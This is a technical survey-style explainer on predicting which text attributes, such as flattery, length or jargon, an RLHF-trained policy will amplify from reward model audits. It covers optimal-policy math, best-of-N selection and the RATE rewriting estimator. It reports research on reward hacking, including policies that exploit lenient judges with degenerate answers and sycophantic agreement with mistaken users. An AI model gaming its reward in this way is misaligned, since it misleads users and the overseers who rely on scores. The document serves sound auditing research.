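# Which estimate of a text attribute's effect on reward predicts what a trained policy will exploit

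## Reward models, text attributes and what is being predicted

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number intended to measure how good the response is. Developers train a language model by scoring its responses with the reward model and making high-scoring responses more likely. The score is never a perfect measure. It may rise with length, bulleted lists or agreement with the user, whether or not these improve the answer, and a language model trained on it can end up overdoing them. Auditors therefore test reward models before training by measuring how much the score changes when a response gains such an attribute. This change can be estimated in several ways, which can lead to different forecasts of what training will do.

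Suppose an auditor collects several hundred existing responses, writes a flattering version of each, and finds that a reward model scores the flattering versions 0.2 points higher on average. That average is not enough to predict whether a language model trained on this reward model will flatter its users. The increase could be 0.2 points on every prompt, or 2 points on one prompt in ten and nothing on the rest. The outcome also depends on how often the language model already flatters and how strongly training optimizes for reward. And as the language model trains, it will write text unlike the responses in the audit, where the effect of flattery on reward may differ.

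In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran an audit of this kind on four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges. To test for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, they generated 100 queries that express an opinion and created a pair of responses to each that differ mainly in how much they agree. Their example of a sycophantic response opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" The commercial judges chose the sycophantic response in roughly 75 to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for human raters. The reward models chose it about as often as the human raters overall, but they often disagreed with the human majority on individual pairs.

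These figures describe the judges, not any model trained with them. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), whose rewriting method the audit used, concede in *RATE* that it is "not completely clear" how a reward model's measured sensitivity carries over to the behaviour of a language model aligned with it.

### From human preferences to an optimized policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt x and the action is the whole response y, so the policy is the distribution π(y|x) from which the model samples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts this distribution in three steps (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). First, developers train a model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human judgements about which of two responses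 is better and fit a reward model r(x,y) to them. Third, they generate responses with the language model, rate them with the reward model, and update the language model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The base policy is the language model before this third step.

Reward models are usually fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response y to response y′ is σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If flattery raises a response's reward by 0.2, the predicted probability that people prefer the flattering version is about 55%. The formula uses only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't determine the overall level of reward for any prompt.

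Because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy", developers do not simply maximize it. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/base(y|x)) over the responses that the new policy writes. Write λ for the optimization strength, which is one divided by the coefficient of the KL penalty. For each prompt, training then seeks the policy that maximizes

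E[r(x,y)] − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ base),

where y comes from π. A λ near zero holds the policy at its starting point, and a large λ lets it travel far in search of reward. If π may be any distribution at all, the problem has an exact solution:

π_λ(y|x) = base(y|x) · exp(λ r(x,y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The reason is short. With this definition of π_λ, the objective for any policy π equals (1/λ) · [log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_λ)]. The term log Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So π_λ is the one maximizer. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing a model's output as it generates text, reaches the same result with a Lagrange multiplier.

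Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels Z(x) and shows that optimization multiplies the odds between them by exp(λ times their difference in reward). Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one plain and one flattering, and the base policy flatters 10% of the time. If the flattering answer's reward is 0.2 higher, the optimal policy flatters 12% of the time at λ = 1, 45% at λ = 10 and 86% at λ = 20. The auditor's small average therefore can't be used to predict how often the trained policy will flatter unless λ is known.

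The units of reward matter for the same reason. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as changing the penalty coefficient, and that two reward models which rank every pair of responses identically can still produce different policies. An audit that reports only how often the flattering version scores higher therefore leaves out the size of the reward differences, which the optimal policy depends on.

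Notation differs between papers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write β for λ, so a larger β means stronger optimization. Lamparth and colleagues and *EXACT* write β for the penalty coefficient, 1/λ, so a larger β means weaker optimization. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write λ for the penalty coefficient.

Actual training only approximates the optimum. The common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, optimize surrogate objectives, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes. Shapira and colleagues expect PPO to approach the formula only near convergence and with a sufficiently flexible model. Some runs also drop the KL penalty. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained with GRPO for 300 steps without one. In theory, λ is then infinite and the formula puts all probability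 on the top-scoring responses. The policy's behavior at step 300 depends on the training trajectory, which the formula does not describe.

Best-of-N applies the reward without any training. It draws N responses to each prompt from the base policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger optimization. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites an upper bound of log N − (N − 1)/N on the output's KL divergence from the base policy, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 3.2 for N = 64. Because the base policy writes every response, selection can return a response with a rare trick only if one of the N draws contains it. A kind of response with a probability of one in a thousand appears at least once in 16 draws about 1.6% of the time.

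### Attributes, effects and estimands

An attribute is a property that a response can have or lack, or have to a degree, such as flattery, length or the use of a certain word. Its effect on reward is a comparison between two texts of which normally only one exists. Take a response to prompt x. Let y(1) be the version of it that flatters and y(0) the version that does not, the two being alike in every other respect. Statisticians call such a pair potential outcomes. The attribute effect for this response is

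r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0)).

If the actual response flatters, it is y(1), and the auditor has to construct y(0), the version without flattery, usually by asking a language model for a rewrite. The wording of that request also defines the attribute. Reber and colleagues observe that asking for a more helpful response changes different things in the text than asking for one made more helpful by extra information or clarification. "More flattering" is just as vague, and auditors who use the term differently will measure the effects of different attributes.

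An estimand is the quantity to be measured, and an estimator is the procedure for estimating it. An auditor can choose either one badly. Suppose the flattering responses in a collection also tend to be longer. If an auditor estimates the effect of flattery as the difference in mean reward between flattering and other responses, the estimate will also include the effect of length. Carefully rewriting responses can give a better estimate, but that won't help if the average effect over existing responses is the wrong quantity to predict from. Reber and colleagues also distinguish three such averages, taken over all responses, those with the attribute and those without it, and find that they can differ substantially.

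It also matters whose text the auditor uses. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the audit distribution, meaning the prompts and responses on which someone tests the reward model, from the policy-induced distribution, meaning the prompts and responses that arise when the policy in training does the writing. The candidate estimands are these:

| Estimand | Quantity |
| --- | --- |
| Reward gap | Mean reward of responses that have the attribute minus mean reward of those that lack it, for the same prompt |
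| Average effect | Attribute effect averaged over a fixed set of existing prompts and responses |
| Conditional effect | Attribute effect averaged within one kind of prompt or content |
| Local effect | Attribute effect on the text the policy writes at a given point in training or, for a graded attribute, the slope at its current level |
| Worst-case effect | Largest attribute effect over a stated set of texts or distributions of texts |

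### Amplification and reward hacking

Amplification is a rise in the frequency or degree of an attribute between the base policy and the optimized one. It is not necessarily bad. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that preference models picked the version formatted as a list 89.5% of the time, and the reward models among them disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of these pairs. A policy that wrote more lists after training on such a reward would have amplified the attribute and quite possibly improved by the raters' standard. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs, so amplification of those attributes would be a worse sign.

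Formal definitions of reward hacking compare a proxy reward, such as a reward model's score, with the true reward, which is what the designer cares about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first such definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*: optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and they prove that over the set of all stochastic policies this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant. Practically every reward model is therefore hackable by this definition, so the definition doesn't help distinguish between them.

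Laidlaw and colleagues instead define reward hacking by a threshold. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In their RLHF experiment, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37 on it, a policy optimized without any penalty scored 9.16, and one with a well-tuned KL penalty scored 16.81.

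This works for a policy as a whole but is too coarse for a single attribute. Training may make answers more accurate and also fill them with compliments, and the total can still end above the base policy. An exploit can also leave quality unchanged. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised an automated judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies verbosity and sycophancy as "feature-level exploitation", the amplification of surface traits that correlate with high scores but do not cause success at the task.

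Amplification of an attribute counts here as reward hacking only if true quality does not rise with it, though quality need not fall. Under this definition, none of the five estimands can predict hacking by itself, because they all describe only the reward. They can at most predict amplification, and finding out whether more of the attribute makes the answers better requires separate evidence.

### Four kinds of prediction

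A forecast about flattery may concern its direction (whether the trained policy will flatter more or less than the base policy), its ranking (whether flattery will grow more, or sooner, than verbosity or jargon), its onset (when in training the rise begins), or the final size of the rise. Predicting one of these correctly is weak evidence of being able to predict another.

Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user states or hints at a false belief and divided them by the sign of the reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more frequent on prompts with a positive gap and less frequent on those with a negative gap. This is good evidence that the sign of the gap predicts whether agreement will rise or fall, at least under selection. The experiment did not compare agreement with any rival attribute, and because best-of-N involves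 no training, it could not show when in training exploitation begins.

Lyu and colleagues studied the ranking and onset of exploitation by training policies on mathematics problems with language models as judges. The judges accepted some degenerate answers as correct, such as a lone opening brace. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once its rate of wrong but accepted answers was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level at two consecutive evaluations. In all 12 main runs where this happened, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest product of two rates measured beforehand: how often the starting policy produced the pattern and how often the judge accepted it.

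In four further runs, the researchers planted two patterns, one that the policy produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. The pattern the policy produced more often came first in all four runs, but by step 300 the one the judge accepted more often had replaced it in three of them.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also suggests that different factors affect when exploitation starts and how far it goes. The experiments used a judge with known, deliberately added biases and mainly trained one small model, Qwen3-4B, against it. Exploitation started earlier for biases that were more entangled with the legitimate part of the reward, and then went less far when the pattern was hard for the model to generate.

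Final size is probably the hardest of the four to predict. In the example with two answers, the same reward difference of 0.2 led to flattery in 12%, 45% or 86% of responses, depending on λ. The difference was fixed in that example, but a real policy's text changes as it trains, and adding a compliment to a response already full of them may no longer raise the reward by 0.2.

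## How optimizing a reward changes the frequency of an attribute

The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(λr), where r is the response's reward and λ is the optimization strength, and then rescales. Many responses share an attribute such as flattery but have different rewards, so the attribute's new frequency depends on how rewards are distributed among responses that have it and among those that lack it. Shapira and colleagues derive an exact formula for the change at any λ. The formula involves only responses that the base policy already writes, so an auditor can in principle evaluate it before training starts.

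### The change as a covariance

Fix a prompt x. Let A(y) equal 1 if response y has the attribute and 0 if it lacks it, and write w(y) = exp(λ r(x,y)) for the weight that optimization gives to y. The constant Z(x), which makes the new probabilities sum to one, is the mean weight over the base policy's responses, E_base[w]. The attribute's frequency under the optimal policy is therefore

E_base[A·w] / E_base[w].

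Subtracting the original frequency, E_base[A], gives

change in frequency = (E_base[A·w] − E_base[A] · E_base[w]) / E_base[w] = Cov_base(A, w) / Z(x).

The numerator is the covariance between A and exp(λr) over the base policy's responses, so the attribute becomes more common exactly when the two are positively correlated. The derivation doesn't require A to be 0 or 1, so it also covers a graded attribute such as length, with mean length in place of frequency.

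For an attribute that is simply present or absent, the covariance has a more useful form. Let p be the attribute's frequency under the base policy. Let M₁ be the mean of exp(λr) over the base policy's responses that have the attribute, and M₀ the same mean over those that lack it. Then

change in frequency = p(1 − p) · (M₁ − M₀) / Z(x).

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base policy shows the attribute half the time, and close to zero when it shows it almost always or almost never. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy which is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, will barely become more sycophantic. That holds only while M₁ and M₀ are of similar size, because Z(x) also depends on them. The odds show this more clearly. The optimal policy produces the attribute with probability p·M₁/Z(x) and omits it with probability (1 − p)·M₀/Z(x). Dividing one by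 the other and taking logarithms gives

new log-odds = old log-odds + log M₁ − log M₀.

The shift in log-odds does not depend on p, the attribute's frequency in the base policy. A shift of 3.7 raises an attribute from 10% of responses to 82%, but raises one that starts at 0.1% to only 3.9%. A shift of 10 raises the rarer attribute to 96%. An attribute that is rare in the base policy therefore takes longer to become common, but it still does if optimization is strong enough.

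In the special case where the attribute adds the same amount τ to the reward of every response, and responses with and without it are otherwise alike, the shift is λτ. The reward gap, the average effect and the worst-case effect then all equal τ, so an auditor can use any of them to predict the shift.

### Weak and strong optimization

When λ is small, exp(λr) is close to 1 + λr. M₁ − M₀ is then close to λ times the reward gap, Z(x) is close to 1, and

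change in frequency ≈ λ · p(1 − p) · (reward gap).

Under weak optimization, the sign of the reward gap therefore determines the direction of change on a single prompt. Over a set of prompts, each gap is weighted by p(1 − p), so a plain average of the gaps can have the wrong sign. Suppose agreeing with the user has a reward gap of +1 on half of the prompts, where the base policy agrees 2% of the time, and a gap of −0.3 on the other half, where it agrees 50% of the time. The average gap is +0.35, but agreement becomes rarer overall because 0.0196 × 1 is less than 0.25 × 0.3.

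Shapira and colleagues prove that if the covariance between an attribute and reward, averaged over prompts, is positive, the attribute becomes more common for every λ up to some threshold. The theorem does not specify the size of the threshold, and above it the attribute can become less common.

Take a prompt to which 90% of the base policy's responses lack the attribute and score exactly 1. The other 10% have the attribute, and of these nine tenths score 0 and one tenth score 4. Responses with the attribute average 0.4, so the reward gap is −0.6 and an auditor who relies on it will expect the attribute to become rarer. Here M₁ = 0.9 + 0.1·exp(4λ) and M₀ = exp(λ), which gives:

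| λ | Frequency of the attribute | Shift in log-odds | Shift divided by λ | Reward gap on the optimal policy's text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 0 | −0.60 (limit) | −0.60 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | −0.05 | −0.52 | −0.43 |
| 0.5 | 9.9% | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 82% | 3.70 | 1.85 | 2.99 |

The frequency falls to a minimum of 9.2% at a λ of about 0.27, returns to 10% at about 0.51, and then climbs quickly. At λ = 2, almost all the responses with the attribute score 4. Such responses made up 1% of the base policy's output. The weak-optimization formula works well at λ = 0.1, but at λ = 1 it predicts 4.6% when the true frequency is 21%.

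Shapira and colleagues give an example of the reverse. Responses with the attribute all score 1, while the others mostly score 0 but occasionally score very high. Weak optimization makes the attribute more common, but strong optimization makes it rarer.

The fourth column divides the shift by λ, which puts it in the units of the reward. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches the difference between the two groups' mean rewards, −0.6. As λ grows, it approaches the difference between their highest rewards, 4 − 1 = 3. So the change in frequency depends mainly on the groups' mean rewards when λ is small, and increasingly on their upper tails as λ grows. If rewards have heavy enough tails, M₁ or M₀ may be infinite.

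In between, the spread of rewards matters. Expanding the logarithms gives

log M₁ − log M₀ = λ · (reward gap) + (λ²/2) · (σ₁² − σ₀²) + …,

where σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of reward within the two groups and the remaining terms depend on skewness and higher moments. If rewards are normally distributed in both groups, the remaining terms vanish. Suppose that agreeing responses score 0.2 less than corrections on average, with a standard deviation of 1 against 0.8. Agreement then becomes rarer up to a λ of about 1.1 and more common beyond it. An audit that reports only mean scores can't detect this.

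The fourth column can also be used to set a penalty on agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty that keeps optimization from making agreement more common while changing the optimal policy as little as possible, measured by KL divergence. It subtracts (log M₁ − log M₀)/λ from the reward of every agreeing response, or nothing if that number is negative. In the example, the penalty is zero at λ = 0.1, 0.85 at λ = 1 and 1.85 at λ = 2. A developer who looked only at the reward gap of −0.6 would apply no penalty at any λ. Shapira and colleagues do not test this penalty in training.

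The last column follows from a lemma in the same paper. As λ increases, the attribute's log-odds change at a rate equal to the reward gap on text from the policy that is optimal at that λ. At λ = 0.5, the attribute is still slightly rarer than at the start, but the gap on the policy's own text has risen to +0.80. An auditor who measured the gap again at that point would expect the attribute to become more common, which is a reason to repeat the measurement during training.

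Like the reward gap, M₁ and M₀ describe an association, so they include the effect of anything that tends to accompany the attribute, such as length. Optimization can therefore make flattery more common even if adding a compliment to a finished response doesn't change its reward. In that case the attribute effect is zero, and even a perfect estimate of it would wrongly predict no increase in flattery.

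### Computing the shift from samples

The formula refers only to the base policy, so an auditor can sample many responses from that policy, score them, and weight each by exp(λr). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses this method as an idealized form of reinforcement learning, with 8,192 base responses per prompt.

The pool has to be large, because at high λ a few top-scoring responses account for most of M₁ and M₀. With 100 samples in the 90/10 example, an auditor has a 37% chance of drawing no response that scores 4. If the sample contains 90 plain responses and ten that score 0, the auditor would forecast that the attribute's frequency falls to 1.5% at λ = 2, when it actually rises to 82%. The reward gap is much easier to estimate, which may be why auditors use it even when they expect strong optimization.

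### Best-of-N responds to ranks

Best-of-N has its own version of the result. Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's responses whose reward is no higher than that of y. For best-of-N to return y, one of the N draws must be y and the other N − 1 must score no higher. Any of the N draws can be the winner, so the probability of returning y is N · base(y|x) · U(y)^(N−1), and

change in frequency = N · Cov_base(A, U^(N−1)).

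The formula is exact if no two draws tie for the highest reward, whereas the formula with exp(λr) describes an optimum that training may never reach. As N grows, U^(N−1) approaches zero except for responses near the top of the ranking, so large N puts more weight on the upper tail, much as large λ does.

The two methods differ in one respect that matters for audits. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the responses, not the size of the differences in reward. Some algebra for N = 2 gives

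change in frequency = p(1 − p) · (2q − 1),

where q is the probability that a random response with the attribute outscores a random one without it. The mean reward gap does not appear. Weak selection therefore depends on a win rate, and weak KL-penalized training on a difference of means.

The 90/10 example has many tied scores, but we can still calculate the attribute's frequency directly. Best-of-N returns a response with the attribute if at least one draw scores 4 or all of them score 0, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N + 0.09^N. This is 2.8% for N = 2, 3.9% for N = 4, 15% for N = 16 and 47% for N = 64. The initial fall is much deeper than under the KL penalty, where the frequency never went below 9.2%. Lowering the top score from 4 to 1.1 would leave all these best-of-N percentages unchanged, but the optimal KL-penalized policy would then not raise the attribute's frequency above its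 initial 10% until λ reached about 23.

Means and win rates can also disagree in rewards learned from people. Shapira and colleagues show that if human preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and data are unlimited, the reward gap equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. A few agreeing responses that raters almost always reject can outweigh many that they slightly prefer in this average. Suppose that 90% of agreeing responses are each preferred to any correction 60% of the time, and the other 10%, which are terrible, only 0.01% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the reward gap is −0.56, because the learned rewards are 0.405 for the first group and −9.21 for the second, with corrections at 0. If the base policy agrees half the time, best-of-2 raises agreement to 70%, whereas KL-penalized optimization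 lowers it slightly for any λ below about 0.23.

If human preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted reward matches raters' preferences even less closely. The paper constructs a case with four responses in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted reward gap is −0.07.

### Tests on sycophancy

To see how often reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user, Shapira and colleagues took questions from SycophancyEval, a benchmark that adds a user's opinion to factual questions from sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They introduced bias by having the user either suggest an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenge the model's initial answer and ask whether it is sure.

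The researchers sampled 128 responses to each prompt. For half of the responses, a system prompt instructed the model to support the user's stance, and for the other half it made factual accuracy the top priority. Three public reward models, ranging from roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. Responses that agreed with the user had the higher mean reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar across reward models and question sets, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. In one of the listed prompt templates the user suggests the correct answer, so the share may include cases where agreeing was not an error.

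The sign of these gaps correctly predicted the direction of change in the best-of-N test described earlier, which sampled responses from a separate model, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3. That result is for the positive-gap and negative-gap prompts as two groups, so it doesn't show how often the sign is right for an individual prompt.

Some of this success was to be expected, because the reward model that produced the gaps also selected the responses. On prompts where it scores agreement higher, it will tend to select agreement. The experiment could still have failed, because the gaps came from responses that other models wrote under special instructions and might not have held for text from the model under selection. The gaps were also differences in mean scores, while best-of-N depends on the highest-scoring responses. The sign of the gap held despite both differences, at least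 on average.

The authors acknowledge a further drawback of the special instructions. A model told to support the user may also write in a more assured or encouraging tone, and reward models may score that tone higher. The tone's effect on reward belongs in the association that the formula uses if the base policy's agreeing responses naturally have that tone, but if the instructions added it, the measured gap is wrong for that policy.

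None of these experiments involved training a policy. Shapira and colleagues did compare the instruction-tuned model with a version that others had already trained with PPO, and found that the PPO version was more sycophantic. This comparison probably does not test the forecast. The PPO version's name contains "segment-ppo", which matches the method of *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), where a reward model scores each segment of a response separately. If the PPO version comes from that work, it was trained on a different reward from the ones that Shapira and colleagues audited. The comparison would then add to the evidence that RLHF can increase sycophancy, but would not test whether a measured gap predicts the increase.

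### What the idealization omits

The formula with exp(λr) assumes that optimization can give every response to every prompt its optimal probability. Real training has to find the high-reward responses by sampling, uses one set of parameters for all prompts, and usually stops before reaching the optimum.

**Exploration.** In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the complete quotation and penalizing length. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. If the quotation adds 1 to the reward, the formula predicts that at λ = 10 the second model should produce it 99% of the time. The models also differed in size and version, so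 the starting frequency may not be the whole explanation. But the researchers found a similar result when they fine-tuned a given model to change its starting frequency. Models that already produced the quotation learned fast, and models that never produced it did not learn.

Clay and colleagues also found that a graded reward, which gives credit for coming closer to the target, can teach behaviours that the base model almost never shows. Rewards for many of the attributes that auditors worry about are probably graded in this way. For example, a reward model can score a slightly flattering response a little higher than a neutral one, so training can move a policy toward heavy flattery in small steps.

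Sampling also affects speed. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a large open-weight model, contains a forecasting equation for GRPO. This algorithm samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces each one according to how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's mean. If a behaviour has frequency p, and its rewards lie g standard deviations above those of the alternatives, then

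rate of change of the log-odds ≈ 2κη · g · p(1 − p),

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. Developers measure g and the initial p from a few dozen groups of scored responses before reinforcement learning begins, so g is a standardized reward gap on the starting policy's text.

In the idealized formula, the log-odds change with λ at a rate equal to the reward gap, without the factor p(1 − p). GRPO introduces this factor because a behaviour that the policy rarely writes gets little reinforcement. With this factor, a behaviour takes 7.6 times as long to go from 1% to 2% as from 10% to 20%, for the same g. Consistent with this, Lyu and colleagues found that the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest product of frequency and acceptance by the judge.

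Reflection AI fitted κη on one training run and reused it for others. A companion equation for the reward itself, which uses the spread of rewards within groups, predicted gains in individual parts of the reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a forecast based only on the best reward among several samples. These correlations are for gains in reward, not changes in the frequency of attributes. For unwanted behaviours, Reflection AI reports that the equation predicted whether each would grow or shrink under different reward functions, and that its developers used such forecasts to suppress unnecessary formatting. This is the developer's own account and gives no success rate for the forecasts, but it is better evidence about training than the best-of-N experiments because Reflection AI trained the policies whose behaviour it forecast.

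The formula treats each prompt separately, so the reward gap on one prompt does not affect another. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes agreement more likely on prompts where it scores well may also make it more likely where it scores badly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a possible example. Many of the early policies gave the same exaggerated answers to all remotely sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The paper attributes this to too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. It does not test whether the habit spread from prompts where it earned a high reward to others where it did not, but a forecast made prompt by prompt would miss such spreading.

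The KL coefficient in a training configuration may be a poor guide to the λ that belongs in the formula, because training can end long before the policy converges. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, which corresponds to λ = 1,000. At that λ, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of one response over another by about 22,000 if its reward were just 0.01 higher. Their policies stayed far from this optimum, limited much more by the length of training than by the penalty. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was less than 0.1 points of reward, and they thought it "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

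Bai and colleagues also found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during much of training. When a policy changes only slightly, the reward gain is proportional to the size of the change, and the KL divergence is proportional to the square of that size. They therefore took the pattern as a sign that changes to the policy stay small for most of training. If that were right, the reward gap would usually be enough to predict whether an attribute becomes more or less common. But the pattern can also arise under strong optimization. If the base policy's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy gains λσ² in reward at a KL divergence of λ²σ²/2. The gain is then σ times the square root of twice the divergence, however large λ is. The pattern therefore does not establish that optimization was weak enough for the reward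 gap to predict the direction of change correctly.

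## Average effects measured by rewriting existing responses

An auditor can compare each response with a rewritten version to separate the effect of flattery from the effects of other attributes that accompany it. But a language model asked to change only the flattery often changes other things too. Reber and colleagues designed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) to correct for the bias these other changes introduce.

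### From a difference in means to a double rewrite

The auditor labels each response in a set of prompts and responses as having or lacking the attribute. The simplest estimate, which Reber and colleagues call naive, is the mean reward of responses with the attribute minus that of responses without it. This is cruder than a reward gap because it pools responses to different prompts. Preference comparisons don't determine each prompt's overall reward level, so if the long responses in a dataset happen to belong to prompts with high levels, length will appear to raise the reward. Like a reward gap, the naive estimate also includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany the attribute, and more data of the same kind will not remove either error.

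Rewriting a response avoids most of this, because the prompt and most of the content stay the same. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make answers longer or shorter, or more positive or negative, without changing anything else. But it made other changes too. For example, it nearly always corrected typos, whichever attribute it was supposed to change.

One example is a short answer about first-person shooter games from the question-answering dataset ELI5. The answer has no capital letters, and the reward model ArmoRM scores it 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scores 0.155, so the estimated effect of length from a single rewrite is 0.038. But the longer version is also tidier than the original. When GPT-4o shortens it again, the result is still tidy and scores 0.147. The rewards of the two rewrites differ by only 0.007.

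RATE uses a language model to rewrite each response twice, first adding or removing the attribute and then reversing that change. It estimates the effect as the average reward of the rewrites with the attribute minus that of the rewrites without it, and doesn't use the rewards of the originals. The paper lists rewards for eight randomly drawn ELI5 answers. On the four short ones, a single rewrite gives an average length effect of 0.029 and RATE gives 0.004. On the four long ones, a single rewrite gives 0.009 and RATE gives about zero. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect of length, but they show how large the correction can be.

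To see when the correction works, write w for the attribute (1 or 0), z for features that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and s for features that it may change, such as grammar. Suppose that the reward is a sum,

r = f(w, z) + g(s),

and that every rewrite draws a new s from the same distribution, whichever way it changes the attribute. For a response without the attribute, a single rewrite then gives on average

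f(1, z) − f(0, z) + [mean of g(s) after rewriting − g(s) of the original].

The first two terms are the attribute effect, and the bracket is the bias. Because s has the same distribution in both of RATE's rewrites, g(s) cancels on average and only the attribute effect remains. The single-rewrite estimate subtracts the bracket when the response already has the attribute. So if rewriting tidies the text and tidiness raises the reward, a single rewrite overstates the effect on responses that lacked the attribute and understates it on those that had it.

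Reber and colleagues prove from these two assumptions that RATE is unbiased if rewards are bounded and the responses are independent draws from one population. Its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses.

Both assumptions can fail. When GPT-4o made a description of a criminal justice degree more negative, it changed "is able to" to "is unable to". The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, and returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o reversed the change. Much of that difference probably reflects the reversed claim rather than sentiment. A second rewrite can't cancel an error that occurs in only one direction. The assumption that the reward is a sum fails if, say, good grammar raises the reward of a helpful answer more than that of a useless one.

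The second rewrite starts from text that the first has tidied. If it tidies the text further, RATE compares text tidied once with text tidied twice. The estimate is then too low for responses that lacked the attribute and too high for those that had it. These errors partly cancel in an average over a balanced dataset, but they distort any comparison between the two groups.

GPT-4o sometimes answered a question it was supposed to rewrite, until the researchers told it not to. It also rewrote responses without seeing the prompt, which probably matters little for length but could matter for helpfulness. Reber and colleagues therefore recommend reading samples of the rewrites and revising the instructions. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

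### Tests of the estimator

Reber and colleagues tested RATE by using a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measuring the effect of length on its scores for film reviews. Because the classifier is very accurate, they assumed that making a review longer would have almost no effect, which gave them a known answer to compare with the estimates. They drew samples of about 9,000 reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. In the first sample, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. As the correlation grew, the naive estimate of length's effect became large, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

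A similar experiment measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's score, using 5,148 responses from HelpSteer selected so that helpfulness was increasingly correlated with complexity. The naive estimate rose with the correlation. The single-rewrite estimate and RATE both stayed nearly constant, and RATE was the more stable. This is good evidence that rewriting removes the effect of complexity from the estimate. It is weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because the true effect was unknown and an estimator with a constant bias would also be stable.

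The choice of estimator also changed the results for public reward models. The naive estimate overstated how much length raised the scores from one such model, FsfairX. Another team had built a successor to correct several of FsfairX's supposed biases, including length. By RATE's estimate, the successor no longer rewarded length but had begun to penalize complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that reports of length bias in reward models may result mainly from naive evaluation.

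Training a policy on FsfairX would still lengthen its responses if longer responses tended to be better in the policy's own text. The naive estimate would predict this only if the dataset showed the same association. Reber and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these reward models, so they do not answer their own question of how measured sensitivity carries over to an aligned language model.

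### Responses that have the attribute and responses that lack it

RATE can estimate three averages. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the attribute effect averaged over all responses in the dataset. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers only responses that have the attribute, so it measures how much reward they would lose without it. The average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) covers only responses that lack the attribute and measures how much they would gain from it. If a share p of the responses has the attribute,

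ATE = p · ATT + (1 − p) · ATU.

The ATE therefore depends on how common the attribute is in the dataset. If half the responses in an audit contain flattery but only 5% of a policy's responses do, the ATT has ten times the weight in the audit's ATE that it would have in an ATE measured on the policy's responses.

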